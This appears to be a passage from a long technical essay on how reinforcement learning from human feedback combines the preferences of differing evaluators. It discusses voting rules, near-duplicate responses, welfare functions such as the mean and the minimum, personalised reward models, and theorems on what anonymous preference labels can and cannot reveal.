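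Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction, or slack, to each response's reward and find the smallest total slack that makes the rewards respect a jury's unanimous and majority preferences. When majorities form cycles, their method drops some of the conflicting majority preferences but keeps every unanimous one. In the one-feature example, a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for B give A, B and C rewards of 0, 2.001 and 2, which produces the ranking BCA.

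The slack works as a diagnostic but not as a reward model, because a new response has no correction of its own. The researchers therefore developed a second method that also penalises mistakes the weighted sum makes on its own. On a deliberation dataset with labels from individual annotators, it produced 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit. They also report an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' published proof, but the theorem still holds once it is corrected.

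More expressive reward models do not remove the problem in principle. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that training can still reverse unanimous preferences when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. They prove the same for small neural networks with one hidden layer, given suitable limits on weight size, and conjecture it for transformers of fixed size. These are again constructed cases, and the researchers note that unanimity becomes rare as the number of evaluators grows.

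Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the comparisons. In the example with R and R′, the unanimous pair had little influence because its two responses had such similar features. They show that a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses in every pair are the same distance apart. A developer can equalise the distances by rescaling, but covering all directions evenly may require reweighting or new data.

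Majority preferences can still fail under these ideal conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that is a defect. If 51% of evaluators hold one set of values and 49% another, strict majority consistency requires the reward to follow the first group completely, and to follow the second group instead if two percent of evaluators change their values. A developer might reasonably prefer a compromise. I think this is a better objection to majority-based rules than Arrow's theorem, because closely divided juries are probably common on the questions where aggregation matters most.

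Richer features can also make pooled labels harder to fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's excess loss into two parts, one from features that fail to distinguish responses and one from preferences that no single reward can express. Suppose two-thirds of evaluators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the features don't distinguish A from C, the reward model must score them equally and misses the preference between them. If the features distinguish all three, the model must fit the whole cycle, which no set of rewards can do. In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot dialogues, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

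This somewhat supports merging rankings first, although Dong and colleagues did not test that approach. A collective ranking contains no cycles, so when majority preferences form a cycle, the voting rule must override a majority before the reward model is trained. More detailed features can then help the model reproduce the resulting ranking.

Developers can also choose a voting rule without relabelling any data. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs loss functions that make a pooled reward model follow particular voting rules. This weakens the claim that developers must combine rankings before training to choose a rule explicitly, though a separate vote is easier to inspect. In either case, the reward model can follow the rule only among the rankings it can express.

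### Near-duplicate responses

Near-duplicate responses cause problems for some voting rules as well as for pooled training. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are then listed as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins because it has the most first-place votes.

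A rule is independent of clones if adding such a duplicate can't change which of the original options wins, except that one clone may replace another. Strictly, two responses are clones if no evaluator ranks any other response between them. The 23-voter jury shows how the rules differ. Add a response B′ that every evaluator ranks immediately below B:

| Rule | Original result | Result with B′ |
|---|---|---|
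| Borda count | C, B, A | B, C, A, B′ |
| Instant runoff | A, B, C | A, B, C, B′ |
| Ranked pairs | B, C, A | B, B′, C, A |
| Copeland | All tied | A and B tied, then B′ and C tied |

Adding a near-duplicate of B moves B from one point behind C in the Borda count to a lead of 47 to 35. Copeland scores also change, because A beats both versions of B while C loses to both. Near-duplicates can therefore still affect results for developers who rely on majority labels.

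Instant runoff and ranked pairs are both independent of clones, so their winners stay the same. But RLHF uses the whole ranking. Under instant runoff, B′ has no first-place votes, so it drops out first and finishes below C, while B finishes above C. The reward model would then learn to score B above C and C above B′, although B and B′ are nearly identical and the jury prefers both to C. Ranked pairs keeps B and B′ together, so it is the safer choice for producing training data.

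The objection therefore applies more to particular rules than to the ranking stage itself. A developer who merges rankings can choose a rule that tolerates duplicates, whereas ordinary pooled training implicitly uses the Borda count.

Voting rules offer this protection only when evaluators treat the duplicates alike. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) notes that developers can merge the data for exact copies before training, but that generated responses rarely match word for word. Two paraphrases may differ in a synonym or in grammar, and an inattentive evaluator might rank another response between them. Near copies can also cause problems after the vote, since the reversal of R and R′ came from a dataset full of them. It therefore makes sense to remove obvious paraphrases before evaluators see the responses, which also spares them from ranking the same answer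 twice.

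## The case for combining ratings predicted for each evaluator

A developer who combines preferences at the rating stage can account for how strongly people feel, which a collective ranking leaves out. A model of individual evaluators can predict how the members of any group would rate any new response, and the developer can combine those ratings under any rule. But the reward then depends on how well a network predicts individual ratings, and recent tests of this are not very encouraging.

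### From evaluators' features to a reward

In the rating-stage procedure that Conitzer and colleagues propose, a network called the individual reward model predicts each person's rating from features such as country or profession. Write ψ(x, f, y) for the rating it predicts that an evaluator with features f would give response y to prompt x. With a representative sample of N profiles, f₁ to f_N, and a cardinal social welfare function W, the reward is

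reward(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

If the developer removes the features, the network can no longer tell evaluators apart, and it becomes an ordinary pooled reward model.

Evaluators can answer in different formats. One might compare two responses, another might give a rating "between 7 and 9", and a third might write a paragraph. Conitzer and colleagues suggest training a separate language model to convert each kind of answer into numerical ratings, then training the individual reward model on those ratings. This makes feedback easier to give, but it adds another prediction step between the evaluator and the reward.

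The sample of profiles determines how much weight each kind of person gets. Suppose 80% of the evaluators are experts, but only 30% of the eventual users are. Experts rate a technical answer 8 and a plain one 6, while beginners rate them 3 and 7.

| Response | Experts | Beginners | Average over evaluators | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Plain | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.7 |

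The technical answer wins if the profiles resemble the evaluators. The developer can correct the imbalance without collecting more labels by drawing profiles that resemble the users, and then the plain answer wins. This works only if the features distinguish experts from beginners and the network was trained on ratings from enough beginners to predict how beginners rate.

### The mean, the product and the minimum

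The developer also has to choose W. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* uses a standard family of welfare functions with one setting, α, which controls how much the rule dislikes inequality. For ratings u₁ to u_n,

W(u₁, …, u_n) = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + u_n^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 this is the mean. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the ratings. As α grows without limit it approaches the minimum, so only the least satisfied person counts.

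Suppose three evaluators would rate one response 6, 6 and 1, and would all rate another response 4. The choice of rule decides which response gets the higher reward:

| Rule | α | Ratings 6, 6, 1 | Ratings 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 4.33 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 3.30 | 4 |
| Minimum | ∞ | 1 | 4 |

The order changes at an α of about 0.37, so a fairly mild aversion to inequality is enough to favour the response that everyone finds acceptable. These figures depend on a 6 from one evaluator meaning roughly the same as a 6 from another.

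The best-known argument for the mean is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses to justify averaging in RLHF. Harsanyi assumed that individual and collective preferences over gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that the collective preferences treat people symmetrically, and that the collective is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these conditions, collective welfare must be the sum of individual utilities, apart from a change of scale. The focus on gambles suits language models, which sample their responses from a probability distribution.

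People who care most about the worst-off can reject Harsanyi's conditions for collective preferences. Suppose response A gives two groups rewards of 6 and 1, response B gives them 1 and 6, and response C gives both groups 3. A welfare function that scores each response separately by its minimum reward ranks C highest, with 3. But a language model that produces A and B half the time each gives both groups an average of 3.5. Someone who cares about the worse-off group's average reward would consider A and B equally good but prefer this mixture to either. That preference violates Harsanyi's axioms, under which a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than both.

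*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the minimum to the language model as a whole. It looks for the model whose worst-served group does as well as possible, so in this example it would favour the mixture over C if the penalty for moving away from the reference model were negligible. Developers don't need to know the groups in advance, because the method learns several reward models at once with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which reward model best explains each person's choices and refitting the reward models to those estimates. The paper proves that a single reward cannot adequately represent diverse preferences, and reports that the method worked with GPT-2 and with Tulu2-7B, a larger open model. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way of mixing preferences after training that takes less computation, says that max-min RLHF has notable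 practical limitations.

### An early working system

A DeepMind system that drafts consensus statements for small groups is the closest thing to an early demonstration of combining preferences at the rating stage. Its developers, Bakker and colleagues, recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, organised them into 746 groups, and asked each person to write short opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, then used each group's opinions to write candidate statements that the group might endorse.

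The reward model took the question, one person's written opinion and a candidate statement, and predicted how much that person would agree with the statement. The written opinion served as the feature vector. It is probably much more informative about someone's view of speed limits than age or income would be, but the developer has to collect a new one for every question.

Participants rated statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings into pairs. They dropped any pair whose ratings were only a point apart, which left 10,434 pairs for the final reward model. They had also fine-tuned Chinchilla on statements that earlier participants rated highly for quality.

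For each question, the finished system used Chinchilla to write 16 candidates. The reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate, and a welfare function selected the winner. Bakker and colleagues used this reranking method instead of reinforcement learning partly because it let them change the welfare function after training.

Groups preferred the system's statements to those of unmodified Chinchilla in more than 70% of comparisons. In a separate test, participants preferred their favourite machine-written statement to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time. This comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because the human authors were stating their own views, not trying to find a compromise.

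Only part of this success came from combining predicted ratings, since the fine-tuned model already wrote better statements without the final selection step. In the researchers' regression, fine-tuning raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49%. Reranking, the step that predicts and combines individual ratings, raised them by another 13%. On unfamiliar topics, the figures were 42% and 30% respectively.

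To test whether the statements reflected the particular people in the group, the researchers also sometimes left out one or two of the five opinions without telling anyone. Participants whose opinions were missing agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the system was not just writing statements that anyone would like. However, the language model also read the opinions when it drafted the candidates, so this result can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

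Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues generated statements using the mean, the product and the minimum, then scored each set on all three. No set scored best on the function used to generate it. The only clear difference was that statements chosen for the highest mean scored better on the minimum than statements chosen for the highest minimum.

The researchers suggest that even the mean tended to help the strongest dissenters, which made the rules hard to tell apart. The way the candidates were produced may also explain the result. All 16 came from a model that was given everyone's opinion and meant to find common ground, so few were likely to resemble the 6, 6, 1 response in the example. The choice of welfare function might matter more for a chatbot that offers sharply different answers, but this experiment doesn't show that.

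### Learning individual rewards from limited labels

Bakker and colleagues could ask people for their opinions, but when a developer has only people's choices between responses, each evaluator may have labelled too few pairs to train a separate reward model. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by sharing most of the model across evaluators.

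Their network reduces each response to a short list of k numbers, the same list for everyone. Each evaluator i has a personal list of k weights, θᵢ, and the evaluator's reward is the weighted sum:

rᵢ(response) = θᵢ · z(response)

where z is the shared list. One number might come to represent formality, for instance, with a positive weight for people who like it and a negative weight for people who don't.

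Sharing a layer across evaluators greatly reduces the data needed. Suppose a pretrained model describes each response with 4,096 numbers and there are 1,000 evaluators. Separate linear reward models would need about 4.1 million weights. A shared layer that first reduces the 4,096 numbers to 8 needs 32,768 weights, plus eight for each evaluator, or about 41,000 in total. For a new evaluator, the developer can keep the shared layer and learn only eight weights.

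Park and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting language model can fall short of the best one for each person. The error from the shared layer shrinks as labels from everyone accumulate, but the error from a person's weights shrinks only as that person provides more labels. The proof assumes that people's true rewards fit this form and that their tastes vary enough to cover every dimension.

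Another option is to group evaluators into clusters and learn one reward for each cluster. The procedure assigns each evaluator to the reward that best explains their choices. Using more clusters represents individuals more closely but leaves fewer labels for learning each reward.

To return to a single reward, Park and colleagues merge the individual rewards with

merged reward = (1/α) × log[average of e^(α × rᵢ)]

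This α works in the opposite direction to the one in the previous formula. As α becomes large and negative, the result approaches the minimum rating. Near zero it approaches the mean, and as α becomes large and positive it approaches the maximum. With ratings of 6, 6 and 1, an α of −1 gives 2.09 and an α of 1 gives 5.60. The formula also works with negative rewards, and adding a constant to all of them does not change which response ranks highest. This matters for scores learned from comparisons because they have no natural zero, and ranking responses by the product of such scores can give a different order when the zero moves.

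The experiments tested only part of this plan. Park and colleagues used the five most active labellers' comparisons of Reddit post summaries, with 5,373 training comparisons from each labeller. With Llama 3 8B, individual and clustered reward models predicted held-out choices significantly better than a pooled model, provided that training also adjusted the upper layers of the language model. Freezing the language model and learning only a final layer worked less well.

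Few datasets offer more than 5,000 comparisons per person. The aggregation experiment also merged rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence rather than the five labellers' rewards, and the researchers reported sample outputs from the result.

### Recent tests of individual reward models

A small follow-up found very little benefit from clustering. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) divided 21 of the Reddit labellers into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The pooled model chose the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% and 52.7% for the two cluster models. All three results are close to chance, and the differences are too small to support much of a conclusion.

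*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more careful test. It splits each person's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation. Setting every deviation to zero leaves one common reward, so the loss in accuracy measures how much the individual part contributes. Rachel Freedman co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 proposal by Conitzer and colleagues.

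The experiments used two datasets that record who made each judgment. PRISM covers people in many countries, and the test included 1,029 of them. Community Alignment is a larger dataset, and the test included 200 people from it, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. The experiments also used artificial preferences to check that the method could find individual differences when they existed.

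| Data | One shared reward | Individual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Invented users with planted tastes | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM responses with planted tastes | 57% | 88% |
| Community Alignment, real judgments | 67% | 67% |

The method detected preferences planted in the data, but modeling people's real individual preferences did not improve its predictions. On PRISM, a person's own reward predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's did. Restricting the Community Alignment test to people with at least 250 comparisons did not help. For new users with five comparisons, fitting a personal deviation reduced accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points.

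If this result holds more widely, it is a serious problem for combining preferences at the rating stage. When the individual reward models make nearly the same predictions, it matters little whether the developer combines them by mean, product or minimum. The developer would have modelled each individual only to recover one shared reward.

Still, Eldagla and colleagues don't conclude that people lack individual preferences. They looked for those preferences in fixed features from an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, whose training may have discarded whatever distinguishes one evaluator from another. The planted tastes can't show whether this happened, because they were inserted directly into the features. Park and colleagues had more success when they let the language model's upper layers adapt, and they also had far more comparisons per person.

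The study also casts doubt on earlier results from LoRe, a personalised reward model with a similar shared structure. LoRe's published code formatted preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected responses as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the rejected response from its punctuation. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, roughly the level of the reward model that LoRe was supposed to improve.

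Models also have considerable room for improvement on benchmarks built for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met these wishes and another that ignored them. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. Reward models fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%.

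Some of the successful choices may not have required personal knowledge. Human raters scored the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chosen ones 4.9 or more, so a judge could sometimes identify the better answer by its general quality. The main comparison also left out users' histories, and each user contributed only one question, which put methods designed to learn from several examples at a disadvantage.

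When Ma and colleagues added the raw history of a user's past questions, accuracy fell. When another model first turned that history into an explicit list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. This fits the success of written opinions in the DeepMind system. A reward model seems to use a direct statement of someone's wishes better than a record from which it has to infer them.

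The evidence is mixed on whether larger models help. *PersRM-R1* (2025) found that larger models predicted personal preferences more accurately, and that models that reason before judging did better than others of similar size. Ma and colleagues found no consistent advantage for size, and one 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than its 7-billion-parameter counterpart in all three subjects.

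### Using the same predictions for different decisions

If individual predictions become accurate enough, developers who combine preferences at the rating stage can test several welfare functions on the same predicted ratings and see which groups each one helps or harms. They can also change the population weights when a product reaches a new country, provided that the model can predict people there. Developers who combine preferences at the ranking stage can recount old ballots under a different voting rule, but they have to retrain the reward model each time, and they can't give more weight to people who were missing from the jury for a prompt.

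Predicted ratings can also serve as the ballots of simulated voters, under ranked pairs or any other voting rule. In the earlier example, a simulated majority would choose the response rated 6, 6 and 1, as two of the three evaluators prefer it. Conitzer and colleagues describe several ways to use such a vote:

- The simulated voters choose the best of several responses, and the developer trains the language model to imitate the winner. This replaces reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training.
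- A rule for electing several winners picks, say, three responses, and the system combines them into one answer that lists typical views.
- The deployed system generates many candidates for each prompt, holds the simulated vote immediately and returns the winner. The developer then doesn't need to fine-tune the language model at all.

The last option resembles the DeepMind reranker, except that it would represent a whole population instead of the few people present. It could take a lot of computation, because 16 candidates and 1,000 profiles require 16,000 predicted ratings for every prompt. A shared representation like Park and colleagues' would reduce the computation considerably, since the network would process each candidate once and then calculate 1,000 short weighted sums.

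The mean takes even less computation. When individual rewards are linear, averaging everyone's ratings gives the same result as averaging everyone's weights and calculating one rating, so the developer could merge the individual models into one ordinary reward model after training. As *The Sign Estimator* points out, a developer who wants only the average reward doesn't need to know each person's reward. The case for keeping individual models is strongest when the developer wants to protect the worst-off, compare several rules or reweight the population.

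*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that max-min RLHF and personalisation make the aggregation rule more explicit, but that some of this work is not yet settled practice. So far, there is better evidence that the design is flexible than that the predictions it relies on are good.

### Separate models or one shared model

A developer who can predict each person's ratings might question the need to combine them. They could instead tailor responses to each user, or follow the clustering approach of Park and colleagues and train one language model for each group.

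Gârbacea (2026) argues for this approach in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. She contends that training on everyone's preferences produces a model for an average user who may not exist. She gives the example of a population where 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats.

Her example is more worrying once we work through the arithmetic of RLHF. A 60% vote share produces a reward gap of about 0.41. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives direct answers half the time and careful answers the other half, training raises the share of direct answers to about 98%. The minority then gets almost no careful answers, even though the majority would lose nothing if the minority got them.

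Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark that tests how well models use a person's past writing and activity. She also argues that developers can store small personal adjustments to a shared model instead of training a separate model for each user. The LaMP gains are compatible with the null result on PRISM and Community Alignment, because a person's past writing is a different kind of evidence from their choices between responses.

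The main objection she considers is that personalisation could destroy shared standards. Regulators and researchers can test one model for bias or dangerous advice, but a system that behaves differently for every user is harder to inspect. She answers with "bounded personalization", in which developers would adapt tone, length, format and technical level to the user but keep factual accuracy and protection against harm the same for everyone. They would personalise answers on political and other value-laden topics only under safeguards such as transparency and user control.

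Gârbacea also acknowledges that a system that has learned a person's weaknesses could manipulate them, and that one that always matches their current views could make those views harder to revise. It could also infer sensitive facts, such as health or political allegiance, from seemingly harmless preferences. She thinks developers can manage these risks, but her evidence that the safeguards would work is weaker than her evidence for the benefits.

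Separate models also don't work for some decisions. Conitzer and colleagues compare the choice to friends who disagree about dinner. The friends can go to different restaurants, but a national government that wants one AI system for all its citizens can't divide the country by preference. Separate systems might also conflict when they pursue their groups' goals. The DeepMind system is an even clearer case, since a consensus statement has no purpose unless the whole group shares it.

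Personalisation therefore seems most convincing for choices that affect only the user, such as the length of an explanation. When a response could affect other people, their preferences count too, and somebody has to weigh them against the user's. Bounded personalisation also requires a collective decision, because people disagree about which topics are sensitive and what counts as harm. A developer who gives every user a personal model still has to combine users' views on what none of those models may do.

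## How much information about each evaluator survives

Step 4 receives a single number for each response, however the developer combines judgments. That number doesn't show who liked or hated the response, or how many people did. The procedures differ in how much of this information is still available when the judgments are combined.

### What each procedure keeps

Four kinds of information could matter: who gave each judgment, how strongly they felt, how the vote split, and how one person's judgments on different prompts relate to each other. A developer may record all four but use very little of this information in training. The table lists what normally reaches the reward model during training (for the rating stage, the individual reward model).

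| | Pooled training | Ranking stage | Rating stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | No | No | Yes, as an identity or a set of features |
| How strongly they felt | Only through how often people choose each response | No | Yes, if they gave ratings; otherwise only through how consistently they choose |
| How the vote split | Yes, if several people judge the same or similar pairs | No | Yes, as the spread of predicted ratings |
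| How one person's judgments fit together | No | No | Yes, if each person judged several pairs |

Pooled training keeps more information about how evaluators' votes split than combining preferences at the ranking stage does, because majority labels record a 60% majority and a 90% majority in the same way.

A voting rule can use more information about each juror than its result contains. Instant runoff needs each juror's full ballot, because when a response is eliminated, its supporters' votes move to their next choices. The Borda count and ranked pairs need only the head-to-head totals. None of these rules connects a juror's ballot on one prompt with the same juror's ballot on another.

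*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many open preference datasets don't release evaluators' identities. MultiPref does, but HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses, does not. For HelpSteer2, the researchers used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for its evaluator. Scores in three of the positions were higher and less varied than in the rest, so position carried some information about scoring habits, but a shared position doesn't establish that two labels came from the same person.

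### Two populations with the same vote share

Suppose A gets 52.6% of the vote against B. Everyone might have a reward gap of 0.104 in A's favour, since the logistic function of 0.104 is 0.526. Or 70% of evaluators might have a gap of 1 and the other 30% a gap of −3:

0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6%

In the second population the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, so a developer who wants the highest average reward should favour A in the uniform population and B in the divided one. Anonymous labels can't distinguish the two populations, because A is preferred in 52.6% of comparisons in both, and collecting more labels only measures that percentage more precisely. Pooled training fits a gap of 0.104 to both populations, and a large jury's majority vote picks A in both.

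Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this for evaluators who always choose the response they value more. For any deterministic method that learns from anonymous comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, there is some population for which the method's ranking differs from the ranking by average reward. For example, if 60% of people choose response A over response B, the labels are the same whether the other 40% prefer B slightly or strongly.

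One might hope that less consistent evaluators would make the problem easier. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a gap of 3 chooses more consistently than someone with a gap of 1, so choices do carry information about strength. But the developer can only see consistency by looking at several choices from one person, and anonymous labels might all come from different people. Shirali and colleagues proved that the ranking by average reward is still impossible to learn from anonymous labels under any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry. Two responses and two types of evaluator are enough. (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang had already proved the Bradley-Terry case.)

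Shirali and colleagues also proved that no estimator in a broad class, which covers most practical training methods, can reliably recover the variance of the reward gap from anonymous labels. This variance measures how much people's preferences differ.

These theorems don't imply that pooled training usually gets the order wrong. As described earlier, it ranks responses by average reward when disagreement has the same distribution for every response. But the developer can't tell from a 52.6% vote share whether that condition holds.

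Forced choice adds another ambiguity because an evaluator with no preference must still pick a response. A nearly even vote could therefore come from two opposed camps, widespread indifference, or a mix of both. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies how asking the same person again and letting people abstain help separate these cases.

### Linking labels from the same person

If evaluators in the example judged A and B twice, independently, those in the uniform population would repeat their first answer about 50% of the time, compared with about 70% in the divided population.

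Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to correct DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs. The developer needs to know that two labels came from the same person, but not who that person was. The labels can even concern different prompts. A network learns how likely one person is to make both choices, and the developer then uses it to estimate how often someone would choose A twice. This gives an approximate variance for the reward gap:

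variance ≈ (P(A twice) − P(A)²) / σ′(g)²

where g is the average gap and σ′(g) is the slope of the logistic curve at that point. The variance then enters the predicted vote share:

vote share ≈ σ(g) + ½ × σ″(g) × variance

where σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Ordinary training uses only σ(g), which amounts to assuming that everyone has the average gap. Shirali and colleagues call the extra term a first-order correction.

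In a small simulation with three groups, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between them. The corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward, as it should have. It did even better when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theoretically recommended level.

However, the correction doesn't fix the 70/30 example, where P(A twice) is 37.5% and the estimated variance is about 1.6. Starting from the pooled solution, it moves the fitted gap from 0.104 to about 0.17, further from the true average of −0.2. It fails because the variance measures only how widely the gaps spread, and here the spread is lopsided, with a minority feeling much more strongly than the majority.

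*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) considers users who compare the same two AI models several times on the same task. With d comparisons from each user, the developer can learn only the first d moments of the users' choice probabilities, which are their average, the average of their squares, and so on up to the dth power. Aiyer and Shao construct pairs of populations that match on all d moments but have average gaps of opposite sign, so d comparisons per user can't always determine the sign of the average gap.

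Detecting a smaller difference in average reward takes more repeats, but the number grows slowly, in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. A more obvious method, which estimates each user's gap within fixed limits and averages the estimates, can need repeats in proportion to 1/Δ².

One of their efficient methods scores a user who picks A w times out of d as

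H(w) − H(d − w), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

With eight comparisons, someone who picks A six times scores 0.95 and someone who picks B every time scores −2.72, close to the gaps of 1 and −3 in the example. The expected score over the 70/30 population first turns negative at eight comparisons per person.

Eight repeats are far more than developers usually have. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, or fewer than three each. Another of their methods uses a random number of comparisons per person. The average was between 1 and 2.24 in simulations, but the method still needed many repeats from a few people. The theory also treats repeated answers as independent, whereas a real evaluator may remember their previous answer.

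Longer rankings also link judgments made by the same evaluator. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise labels can mix the preferences of hidden groups so that no analysis can separate them, and that developers may need comparisons among three responses. InstructGPT's evaluators already ranked several responses at once, but training on separate pairs discards the information that the same person judged them all.

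### Getting a label from every type of evaluator

Shirali and colleagues also consider the most favorable case, in which every type of evaluator labels every pair. A developer can then train a language model directly towards the average reward, but the known method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Among those pairs, the odds that all types prefer A to B, rather than B to A, depend on the sum of their reward gaps, and therefore on the average gap.

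The researchers tried to find a direct training loss that also used the disagreements. They proved that with more than three types of evaluator, a direct loss can reliably find the best model only if it discards every pair on which the types disagree. The proof covers losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give them.

Requiring unanimity could waste a lot of data. If ten evaluators represent the 70/30 population, seven with a gap of 1 and three with a gap of −3, all ten would agree on this pair in about one of every 10,000 rounds of voting.

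The researchers also tested unanimous labels with Llama 3 8B and three invented types of evaluator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. They sampled simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed, which would be much harder with people. A reward model trained on these labels agreed with the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for a pooled reward model.

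Individual reward models avoid the waste, because the developer can use their combined ratings to relabel every pair. Shirali and colleagues consider this more practical when the developer can learn individual rewards. However, it requires extra training and storage for each type of evaluator.

### Measuring strength without identities

Knowing who gave a label matters less if the label records how strongly the person feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to anonymous numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average reward. In the 70/30 population, the reported gaps of 1 and −3 average to −0.2, and computing that average doesn't require knowing who reported which gap.

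People use rating scales very differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared aesthetic ratings with pairwise choices. On a five-point scale, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed more closely when they compared pairs. Numerical ratings therefore add information about the strength of preferences, but they also reflect personal scoring habits, which the developer can't correct without knowing which ratings came from the same person.

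A more limited approach is to ask people whether a response meets a fixed standard. Distributional preference learning, described earlier, tries to estimate both the average reward and its spread from anonymous comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons can't determine both, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The paper proposes adding two anchor labels per response, which indicate whether its reward exceeds each of two thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and rewards follow a normal distribution. If a response passes the lower threshold for 84% of people and the higher one for 50%, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. This method assumes that everyone understands the thresholds in the same way.

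Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches b, and they choose option A, or −b, and they choose option B. The evidence drifts at a rate v, which is A's value minus B's, so people with stronger preferences tend to decide faster. The chance of choosing A is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a different scale.

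Response times distinguish the two populations in the example. With b at 0.5, choices of B in the divided population would take about 20% less time on average than choices of A, because most choices of B come from the people with strong preferences. In the uniform population, both choices would take equally long.

The method first estimates b from the distribution of response times, in which the very fastest answers are the most informative. It then counts each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that is larger for fast answers, and averages the results. Echenique and colleagues prove that with enough data this average approaches the true average gap, even if every label comes from a different anonymous person.

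In simulations, the error of the Bradley-Terry estimate stopped falling as the data grew, while the response-time estimate kept improving. Another test used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The goal was to recover the average of the participants' individually fitted preferences from an anonymous sample. With 5,000 choices, the estimates with and without response times were both very close to that average, with cosine similarities of about 0.998 and 0.994 respectively (1 means the same direction).

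Chatbot responses would be a harder test because evaluators may spend most of their time reading, and a long response takes longer to read whether or not anyone likes it. The main theory also assumes that everyone shares the same boundary, so if evaluators differ in how cautious they are, a hasty person can look like someone with strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so developers can't simply apply the method to old labels.

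### How the rating stage can lose the same information

Of the three procedures, combining preferences at the rating stage arguably best preserves individual differences. But it combines predictions about evaluator profiles, and the network can distinguish evaluators only by the features it receives. Without any features, the individual reward model that Conitzer and colleagues propose is a pooled model, and leaving out some features pools the evaluators who differ only in those features.

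Suppose profession is the only feature, and nurses are divided 70/30 as in the example. A network trained on their comparisons learns a gap of 0.104 for nurses. Averaging its predictions over a thousand sampled nurse profiles still gives 0.104. The impossibility results apply again within each group of evaluators who share the same features.

Giving each evaluator a separate identity avoids this, but the network then needs enough labels from every person. The network also can't represent a member of the public who never labelled anything, whereas it can if it uses a profile of general features. So the rating stage works best if a few features that developers can collect from anyone explain most of the differences between people.

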